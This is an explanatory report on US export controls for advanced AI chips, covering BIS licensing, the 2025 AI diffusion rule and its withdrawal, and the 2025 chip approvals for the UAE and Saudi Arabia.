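# Have large AI chip approvals for the Gulf weakened the credibility of US export controls?

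## How do US controls on AI chips work, and what does it mean for them to be credible?

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful processors, or servers containing them, to certain countries and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides who gets a licence. The chip controls are a small part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and some military items. BIS introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, for China, and extended them to the Gulf and other regions a year later. The licence requirement for the Gulf was therefore about eighteen months old in May 2025, when the United States agreed in outline to very large chip sales to the United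 Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

Critics argue that the sales showed the controls to be negotiable and so made them less credible. Defenders think Washington used its leverage well. Both claims depend on what the controls require and who has to believe in them.

### Why chips

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that extended the controls beyond China, explains why the US restricts these chips. Developers use them to train advanced AI models, which can help design weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, speed up military planning and logistics, and improve surveillance. The Chinese government wants such models so that its military can overtake those of the United States and its allies. Chips are also easier to control than most of what goes into AI, because they are physical objects that somebody has to ship, whereas anyone who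 obtains a trained model can copy it.

BIS is a small agency for the work it does. Its staff handle every item under the EAR, for every country, not only AI chips. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in fiscal 2013, and had not assessed its long-term staffing needs in light of its growing workload.

### One export, from order to inspection

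Suppose that a US server maker has an order from a data-centre company in Riyadh for servers holding several thousand AI chips.

The exporter first classifies the product. The main measure is "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Under the 2023 rule, any chip that scores 4,800 or more falls into the top category of control. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 also falls into it if its "performance density", the score relative to the chip's area, is high enough. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise match a restricted chip by connecting many smaller ones. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips on easier terms.

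Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. The EAR sort countries into Country Groups, which can overlap and are listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A:5, which includes Germany, Japan, Poland and Switzerland, gets the most favourable treatment. Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. These lists date back to 1996, and BIS did not design them with AI chips in mind. The 2023 rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country in D:1 (a national security list), D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or in A:6, a smaller and less favoured list. The order from Riyadh therefore needs a licence because Saudi Arabia is in D:4. Israel is also in D:4, but this rule doesn't require a licence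 for it because it is in A:6 as well.

The exporter must then check who the customer is. It needs a licence to supply any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever that company operates. If the Riyadh firm were a subsidiary of a Chinese group, BIS would treat the application much as it would treat one for a customer in Shanghai. The exporter must also consider how the customer will use the chips, since military and certain other uses have their own licence requirements.

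Some exports that would normally need a licence can go ahead under a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. Otherwise the exporter must apply for a licence. According to the National Law Review, a typical application includes a technical description with quantities and values, the names and owners of everyone who will handle or use the goods, a statement of the end use (often with a signed certificate), and supporting papers such as contracts. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* requires the government to resolve each application, or refer it to the president, within 90 calendar days of registering it.

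How BIS weighs a license application depends on its review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the government needs a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial, the applicant needs exceptional grounds to succeed. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for the Gulf, provided that the buyer had no parent in a D:5 country. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, a 2025 Just Security analysis, overstates the rule when it refers to an earlier "ban" on chip exports to the Middle East. The rule did, however, let officials delay a shipment or attach conditions to it.

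Those terms can control much of how a data centre is run. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2025) expected licences for the Gulf projects to ban Chinese-origin technology and personnel, require logging and audits, and give the United States inspection rights.

BIS carries out end-use checks, some before it grants a licence and others after delivery, according to Commerce OIG (2026), the Commerce Department's inspector general. A separate audit by Commerce OIG (2026) found that export control officers verify less than 1 per cent of the items that go to China and Hong Kong each year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy, separates three things an inspector might want to know: where the chips are, who is using them, and for what. An inspector who counts servers in a Riyadh data centre learns where the chips are, but not whether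 a customer in Shenzhen is renting them.

### Destination and end use

A destination control covers all exports of a given kind to a given country, while an end-use control covers exports for a given purpose or customer in any country. Destination controls are easy to administer because the address is on the shipping papers, but they restrict honest and dishonest buyers alike and put a whole country under suspicion. End-use controls leave honest buyers alone, but they generally apply only where the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which a buyer who means to break the rules will try to hide.

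A German company can buy advanced AI chips without a licence, but a Chinese cloud company needs one to buy the same chips for a building in Frankfurt. The rule for Chinese-headquartered firms has been in force since November 2023. Exporters were still unsure about it in 2026, when BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it applied to these firms everywhere outside the United States.

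The most recent rule, in force since 19 November 2026, contains both a destination control and an end-use control. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the destination control, a new licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered firms. It also describes the end-use control, which applies worldwide to data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies from China and other D:5 countries.

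### From China to the Gulf

The October 2022 rule required licences for advanced AI chips going to China. Within a year, BIS had concluded that the rule had gaps. Some chips just outside its limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it restricted. Chinese companies were also buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China that contained them.

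The dispute over the Gulf repeatedly raises two different problems, diversion and remote access. Diversion occurs when an exported chip is moved to a user or country that the exporter was not allowed to supply, as when a trader in a third country resells servers to a buyer in Shenzhen. With remote access, the chip stays where it is and a customer elsewhere uses it over a network. An inspector can in principle discover diversion by finding an empty rack, but that check does not detect remote access because the chips are still there.

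BIS widened the licence requirement to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, which brought the Gulf states under the rule. Its stated aim was to prevent diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China. The rule did less to restrict remote access. Its headquarters test stopped Chinese companies from filling their own foreign data centres with new chips unless they had a licence. But in 2023 BIS wrote no specific licence requirement for data centres that an Emirati or Malaysian company owned and rented out to Chinese customers, and asked cloud companies for comments on what further rules might be workable.

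BIS took three more years to introduce a rule aimed directly at such rentals. In the meantime, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers, was withdrawn without being enforced. BIS (2026) announced the new control in November and said it was meant to treat remote access in the same way as physical shipments. The control applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, has a total processing performance above 12 million, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s or far fewer of the newest chips.

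### Credible to whom?

In this dispute, credibility is the degree to which other governments and firms expect the United States to apply its stated rules, penalties and promises. It can vary between audiences, and at least four audiences matter.

For the controls to be credible, China has to expect denial. A Chinese company that thinks Washington will give way has every reason to wait, lobby and offer something in exchange. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* records that on 15 January 2026 certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, went from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions are strict, and those in the Federal Register text include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume of the same product that goes to customers in the United States. Still, the H200 scores more than three times the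 4,800 threshold, and a Chinese buyer could now hope for approval. Any loss of Chinese belief in US resolve since then may owe more to this decision about China than to anything Washington did in the Gulf.

For the controls to be credible, buyers in other countries, including traders, server resellers and data-centre owners, have to expect a penalty if they divert chips. They care about whether BIS will find out and what will happen if it does.

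Allies, however, judge Washington by whether it bears costs comparable to theirs. The United States asks them to restrict their own companies' sales to China, especially of chipmaking equipment, and they may reasonably ask what it is giving up. BIS's *FY 2025 Annual Report* acknowledges that some partners' and allies' controls still do not match US controls and names chipmaking equipment as a particular concern.

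Partners such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia need to believe that Washington will keep its promises, because they commit land, power and billions of dollars before most of the chips arrive. Just Security describes how each side could respond if it thought the other had broken the bargain. The United States could cut back or withdraw export licences. The Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or, at the extreme, try to seize the chips.

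A single decision can strengthen some of these expectations and weaken others. Suppose BIS suspends deliveries to a Gulf data centre on good but incomplete evidence that chips have gone missing. Traders elsewhere learn that the penalty is real, and allies see Washington give up a large sale. But the host government, which has already built the data halls and the power plant, learns that deliveries can stop on suspicion. If BIS lets the shipments continue, the host is reassured, but traders have reason to doubt that the penalty will be enforced.

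Something similar happened in 2026. In May, BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that its guidance on Chinese-headquartered firms did not require them to stop using the chips they had, "until further notice". In November, as Morrison Foerster explain, it gave data centres already selling computing above the new threshold to such firms 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The change gives Chinese companies that rent chips abroad more reason to believe that the US will deny them access. It also showed operators with long leases to those companies how quickly US terms can change, although "until further notice" had made clear that the May guidance was provisional.

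### The arithmetic of deterrence

For buyers, credibility comes down to a simple condition. Write *p* for the probability that BIS detects a diversion, *F* for the penalty and *G* for the gain from diverting. A buyer who cares only about money will obey if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

In a hypothetical case, a trader can earn an extra $4 million by reselling a shipment of servers to China, but would lose $50 million in fines and business if BIS found out. If the chance of detection, *p*, is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is $5 million, which is more than the trader would gain. At 5 per cent it falls to $2.5 million, and diversion becomes profitable. The break-even point is 4 ÷ 50, or 8 per cent. At 1 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to deter the trader. The inspector general's figure of less than 1 per cent measures how many items were checked in China and Hong Kong. It is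 not an estimate of *p*, because investigators also learn of diversion from informants, customs records and exporters. But it does suggest that inspections alone will not deter much diversion unless BIS chooses its targets well.

The condition also assumes that Washington will punish any violation it detects. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and the condition becomes *p* × *q* × *F* > *G*. If the trader in the example faces a 10 per cent chance of detection but thinks the US government would punish only half of the violations it detects, the expected penalty falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, and diversion becomes profitable again even though BIS is just as likely to detect it. A large supply agreement with a friendly state can raise *F* above what a small trader would face, because the buyer could lose years of future deliveries. It may also lower *q*, since the United States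 would risk losing investment and a diplomatic relationship by punishing the buyer.

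## What did the AI diffusion rule require, who objected, and how did it end?

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration tried to set in advance how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. BIS announced the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025 and published it on 15 January. The rule formally took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Days before that date, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Country-by-country deals with the Gulf replaced this fixed system. Friendly governments also complained about the rule with unusual frankness, which shows how allies react when Washington ranks them.

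### The tiers and the caps

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulatory text. The rule required a licence to send the most tightly controlled chips to any country, but eased that requirement to very different degrees.

Eighteen allies and partners kept nearly unrestricted access to chips: the United Kingdom, Norway, ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies there could import chips under a licence exception once the buyer had signed a certificate promising not to pass them to companies from outside the group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well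 as where the chips would go, so an Emirati company could not use it to fill a data centre in France.

The rule applied a presumption of denial to exports of any quantity to China, Russia, the other D:5 countries and Macau, and to their companies' operations abroad. This was mostly existing policy.

Nearly all other countries were in a middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. BIS would presume approval for exports to each middle-tier country until the licensed total reached 790 million points of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse further exports after that. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick at the time, scores a little over 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Because BIS set the cap in computing power rather than chips, a country that bought newer processors would reach the cap with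 fewer chips. The Swiss non-profit CH++ put Switzerland's share at around 16,500 chips of the latest generation, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*.

Buyers had several ways around the cap:

| Route | Limit in total processing performance | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–2027, under licence | 790 million | 50,000 |
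| One country with a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

The approved companies, which the rule called validated end users, had by far the loosest limits. A company from the United States or one of the 18 could apply for a single "universal" authorisation and then build data centres anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau. It could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the US and the 18, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the US. A company from the middle tier could apply for a "national" authorisation, one country at a time, if the host government had an arrangement with Washington. The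 limit under that authorisation rose every quarter.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a set of questions and answers, confirms that chips for approved companies did not count against the host country's cap. By 2027 one approved company could therefore hold more than six times as many chips as everyone else in the country could buy under licence. The 50,000-chip cap applied only to buyers that BIS had not approved, though press reports in the middle tier tended to present it as a national ceiling.

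Approval required a company to run its data centres to FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. Server halls could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless an intrusion alarm could bring a response within 15 minutes. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services needed an escort to enter. The company had to report the chips at each site twice a year and show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese firms. An applicant for national approval also had to describe how it could prove that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

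These conditions covered diversion more thoroughly than remote access. An approved company needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models for outsiders, but it could rent out chips for running already trained models.

The rule also controlled the weights of advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and the part a thief would want to copy. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set the threshold at 10^26 computational operations and exempted models whose developers had released the weights openly.

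### The case for ranking countries

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the announcement that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and close allies, while American AI spread elsewhere, and would counter "serious circumvention" of the existing controls. BIS also argued, in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that more capable models would help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons and would strengthen cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

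The other was predictability. The preamble notes that the law behind US export controls calls for BIS rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and BIS's questions and answers describe the caps as a three-year roadmap for industry. But BIS declined to set caps beyond the end of 2027, saying that security needs and the industry were changing too fast.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published a week before the deadline, is the best independent defence of the rule. It argues that capping all middle-tier countries at once leaves smugglers fewer places to go than adding restrictions region by region. After Washington extended the controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. If Washington restricts Southeast Asia next, the trade may move to India or Latin America, and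 each extension requires another list of countries and starts another dispute. The cap also gives every middle-tier government a reason to bargain, since it can earn more chips through better security or closer alignment with Washington.

The Carnegie Endowment wanted to change the rule by moving Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and the entire EU into the favoured group, raising India's cap, and dropping the 7 per cent limit, which it thought did little for security. It also wanted to cut the licence-free allowance from 1,700 H100s to around 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and claim the allowance for each. The rule counted all purchases by one ultimate parent together, so the buyer would have had to hide who owned the shells. But thirty well-hidden shells could have bought about 51,000 H100s in a year without a licence, slightly more than the host country's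 cap for three years.

### What the middle tier said

Poland and Switzerland both belong to Country Group A:5, so the 2023 rule let them buy advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS drew up a new list for the diffusion rule's top tier and left both countries off. Both governments saw this as a demotion, and it was one relative to their place in Washington's own Group A:5.

Polish politicians mostly objected to the status. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, called the decision "a bad signal for Poland" and said Washington did not understand that it had "a loyal ally", according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report by PAP, the Polish state news agency. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) translates several Polish reactions, including President Andrzej Duda's statement that Poland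 had ended up with countries "not considered the most friendly and secure". The development minister, Krzysztof Paszyk, described European allies as "collateral damage". Jarosław Królewski, who runs an AI start-up and so had business reasons to object, wondered whether it was the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War.

The reaction was strong for a limit that had not yet stopped any shipments. But Small Wars Journal points out that the United States was supplying Poland with F-35 fighters, which is hard to reconcile with doubts that Poland can protect sensitive American technology. It blames poor communication more than the policy itself, and the Polish ministry said that nobody had consulted it.

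The European Commission objected on behalf of the 17 EU members outside the top tier. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the 17 as Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and the 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004. Members of the Parliament complained that the tiers divided the single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely between member states. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, said the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

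The single-market complaint was partly commercial. A data-centre company choosing between Germany and Poland would have faced a cap on AI chips only in Poland, though EU law treats the two countries as one market. Portugal, which the Commission's protest also covered, was at the same disadvantage against Spain.

#### What it would have cost

In Switzerland, the rule raised concerns about research. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs an AI centre at the federal technology institute in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that nobody could plan five years of purchases without knowing whether the orders would arrive. CH++ estimated that Switzerland's 20 largest companies alone could use up about 60 per cent of the country's cap. The national supercomputer, Alps, contains 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. If each counts as one H100, Alps amounts to a little over a fifth of the cap, although it would not have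 counted towards the cap because it already existed. Its operator expected trouble only if the limits persisted and it wanted an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, after the published caps had expired.

Israel had both military and commercial concerns. Colonel Elad Dvir, head of the Defence Ministry's AI branch, told a parliamentary discussion that most of the restrictions would fall on the defence industries and that Israel was "moving away from defense independence". The ministry had begun speeding up purchases to get ahead of the rule, according to *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* in Globes, an Israeli business newspaper. Globes expected most local companies to stay under the licence-free allowance. It was more concerned that the 7 per cent limit might lead Microsoft, Amazon or Google to build their data centres in another country.

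Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that European researchers feared for plans to train models on EU supercomputers. In Poland, the deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, conceded that the limits might not stop Polish AI in the short term, but he was more worried about public procurement. He said the map ran to 2027, but a new administration was coming in and "may arrange the world completely differently".

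India's size made the cap a more immediate problem. The Carnegie Endowment expected India to reach its limit quickly, since the same 790 million cap applied to India, with 1.4 billion people, and to Malta. It names India and Israel among the partners that complained about exclusion from the favoured group, but doesn't quote an Indian official.

Overall, the economic complaints look weaker than the political ones. Most of the predicted damage was several years away or depended on future caps, and a government that wanted more chips could have doubled its cap or helped a local company win approval. The uncertainty was still a real problem, because data centres take years to plan.

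#### Why us?

The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked for a reason. "Are they security concerns? Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" he said, according to Swissinfo. Standerski also complained that the outgoing administration had not been able to give Poland a "specific reason" for its place in tier two, according to GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*, a repost of a news report.

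Observers had to guess why countries had been placed in the middle tier. Globes suggested that these countries lacked laws to stop technology leaking to China and Russia, and that Israel was there because it had not concluded a technology-security agreement that Washington had wanted since 2021. That may be right about Israel, but it is less convincing for the EU, where members in both the top and middle tiers had acted together. Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that all the member states had added AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies to their export control lists.

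The regulatory text names the 18 top-tier partners but sets no test for joining them. The Carnegie Endowment noted that it did not mention the possibility of moving up. I think this was the rule's worst fault as a source of leverage. A government can respond to a demand for better customs checks or screening of Chinese investment, but it can do little about an unexplained ranking except object.

### The chip and cloud companies

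American chip and cloud companies also opposed the rule, and they stood to lose sales. Nvidia, for example, sells most of the world's AI chips. Microsoft urged the Trump administration to ease the restrictions. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, asked why Israel and Yemen were in the same tier, according to CTech, another Israeli business publication. Oracle was planning a $6.5 billion data centre in Malaysia, which was also in the middle tier, according to Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*.

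The companies' broader case was that capped customers would turn to Chinese suppliers rather than go without AI. The Carnegie Endowment, which does not sell chips, also took that risk seriously, at least for harsher versions of the policy, and agreed that the 7 per cent limit made little sense. Glueck's question about Israel and Yemen is also a good one, because a tier that holds most of the world's countries reveals little about the risk that any one of them poses. But the obvious remedy is more tiers or different caps, and Oracle wanted far fewer restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Oracle's ambition to "flood the zone" with American products.

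Large American cloud companies, however, stood to gain from the rule. Universal approval would have let them build across the middle tier with one authorisation, while local competitors applied country by country, under caps and with their governments' help.

### The withdrawal

The comment period drew 67 responses, according to the Federal Register (2025), but the administration decided to drop the rule before the period closed. On 7 May 2025 the Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) then announced that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had told enforcement officials not to apply it. The PDF of the announcement is dated 12 May and the web version 13 May. President Trump was about to visit the Gulf, where he agreed in outline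 to very large chip sales that same week.

BIS said it was ending the rule because the rule would have burdened American companies, stifled innovation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The complaints from Warsaw, Bern and Brussels support the diplomatic reason, so it was not a pretext invented for the Gulf.

It is harder to say whether this was the main reason. Globes credited the withdrawal to pressure from Nvidia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and noted that Israel, which also benefited, was low on Washington's list for a follow-up deal. Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, welcomed the change anyway. The Globes account is an interpretation of motives without documentary proof, but it shows that, from another middle-tier country, the Gulf appeared to be first in line for a follow-up deal after the rule was withdrawn for everyone.

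BIS issued three pieces of guidance with the announcement, all aimed at China. One warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. Another warned of the consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. The third advised American companies on how to protect their supply chains against diversion. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, the guidance on training relied on the EAR's existing end-use rules. The administration had therefore moved from capping quantities to relying on exporters to find out about their customers.

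BIS also promised a replacement. Earlier that spring, officials had been considering dropping the tiers and cutting the licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s to 500, CTech reported. In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block expected the replacement to deal with smuggling and serve as leverage in trade talks.

### Eighteen months on the books

No replacement followed in 2025. The government's regulatory agenda described a plan to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and put a more streamlined framework in its place, which suggests that BIS meant to keep some of it. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations (Chemical Facility Security News blog, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). BIS withdrew it fifteen days later (Chemical Facility Security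 News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). It never published the draft, so nobody outside government can say how much of the tier system the rule would have kept.

The rule's original text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether BIS could lawfully set a rule aside by press release. GAO answered on 12 May 2026. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect because BIS had only begun the process of rescinding it. In the web version of the press release, the department "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version, dated 12 May 2025, it "initiated" one.

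GAO then looked at the decision not to enforce the rule. Commerce argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed because Commerce had promised not to enforce an entire rule against anyone, whereas setting priorities among violations would have left everyone's obligations unchanged. Commerce had also told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact" on the market, which suggests that it was more than an internal matter. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, and that the law required BIS to submit it to Congress before it could take effect.

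*BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that the finding had little practical force because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. But it left exporters in an awkward position, since an American company sending a large order to Warsaw was, on the face of the regulations, breaking a licence requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to weigh the risk for themselves.

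#### How the China rule got caught up in it

A more serious problem was that the rule's drafting left it unclear whether BIS would still enforce its 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies. The diffusion rule required a licence for everyone everywhere, which made that separate requirement unnecessary, so BIS moved it into the new worldwide provision. BIS then said it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

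Chip shipments to Shanghai or Riyadh needed a licence under the 2023 rule because of their destination, so the location of the customer's headquarters made no difference. But it was unclear whether a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, or in Malaysia as the rules then stood, could receive chips without one. When exporters asked, BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it had never stopped enforcing the licence requirement for such customers. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt, it explained that the non-enforcement policy covered advanced chips only where neither the customer nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

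Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created. BIS was applying one paragraph of its regulations to some customers but not to others, and it took more than a year to say so plainly, which gave anyone who wanted to sell to a Chinese subsidiary abroad a somewhat plausible excuse in the meantime.

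BIS finally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also set new licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. According to the notice, the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". BIS issued the notice as an interim final rule, which takes effect on publication and invites comments afterwards. BIS could presumably have used the same procedure in May 2025 to issue a short rescission that kept the 2023 requirement.

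### Can a rule that never applied lose credibility?

A rule can lose some credibility even if it never takes effect, because governments start reacting before it binds them. At least some governments took the diffusion rule seriously. Israel's Defence Ministry brought purchases forward. Israel also negotiated with Washington over wider controls on its own exports and closer scrutiny of Chinese investment, and Globes' sources said it was ready to compromise. Switzerland hired the lobbying and law firm Akin Gump to secure full access to chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. Latvia's foreign ministry mentioned the planned American limits when it announced its own tighter controls.

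But the same governments plainly hoped to negotiate their way out of the restrictions. In February 2025 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said of American officials lifting them, "They plan doing it." Standerski told reporters that Poland had a big chance of reaching tier one. These governments had good reason to hope, since an outgoing administration had written the rule and left its successor four months to change it. Washington cannot have lost much credibility by dropping a threat they already discounted so heavily, but it did give up leverage, in Israel's case while the talks were still going on.

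The effect also depends on the audience. China learned little about American resolve from the end of the tiers, because the presumption of denial for its own purchases did not depend on them. The middle-tier allies were mostly relieved. In August 2025 the EU agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt US security standards against leaks to "destinations of concern", according to Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers*. This is some evidence that dropping the tiers did not discourage European cooperation, though it does not prove that dropping them won it, because the commitment was part of a wider trade deal.

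European unease also persisted. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most powerful AI models, Virkkunen repeated that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily (2026). The tiers were gone by then, and the worry had become that Washington could cut off a friendly country at short notice, under any rule it chose.

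Exporters and resellers had the best reason to take the controls less seriously. BIS had publicly said it would not punish one group of violations, yet it expected companies to believe that the chance of punishment was unchanged for another group under the same paragraph of the regulations. It had also promised a replacement rule and then gone 18 months without one. BIS could have abandoned the tiers without either failure. A new administration is entitled to reject its predecessor's policy, and a quick, clean repeal would have left no doubt about the China rule.

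The withdrawal affected middle-tier countries differently. Poland, Switzerland and Israel could keep buying chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed one because the 2023 rule continued to apply to them, but they no longer faced a numerical cap. Under the diffusion rule, a Gulf project much larger than 50,000 H100s would have needed an approved company, an agreement between governments and the full list of security conditions. After May 2025, Washington and the buyer could negotiate the project's size and safeguards.

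## What was approved for the Gulf in 2025, and on what terms?

When President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, newspapers reported that the UAE would be able to buy half a million advanced AI chips a year. A year later, the Emirati ambassador in Washington announced that a "first batch" had arrived, without giving a number. Coverage of that year often confuses company deals, government frameworks, export licences and deliveries. The deals stated what companies hoped to buy. The frameworks set out governments' aims but did not themselves permit any exports. BIS granted licences, which allow a particular exporter to supply a particular buyer, and in some cases chips then arrived.

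| Stage | Buyer | Date | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced deal | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s |
| Announced deal | Humain | November 2025 | up to 600,000 chips over three years, some for US sites |
| Framework | UAE as a whole | May 2025 | reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year |
| Licence | Microsoft, for the UAE | September 2025 | equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| Licence | Oracle and other US companies, for the UAE | reported October 2025 | several billion dollars' worth |
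| Licence | G42 (UAE) | November 2025 | equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Licence | Humain | November 2025 | equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Delivery | Humain | December 2025 | some, number not published |
| Delivery | G42 | by May 2026 | "first batch", number not published |

The GB300 was Nvidia's most advanced product at the time. G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser. Humain is G42's Saudi counterpart. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched it shortly before Trump's visit.

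### The framework and the half-million figure

The two governments announced the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" on 15 May 2025. The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. The UAE promised to prevent the chips from being diverted and to check who was using them. The announcement does not give the number of chips. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), a joint working group to implement the plan would start within 30 days.

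The figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from unnamed officials and others who described a draft. Freifeld reported in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the quota would run at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and American companies with data centres in the UAE would get the rest. The draft set this quota before the two sides had agreed on the security requirements or the definition of an advanced AI chip, which a working group would decide later.

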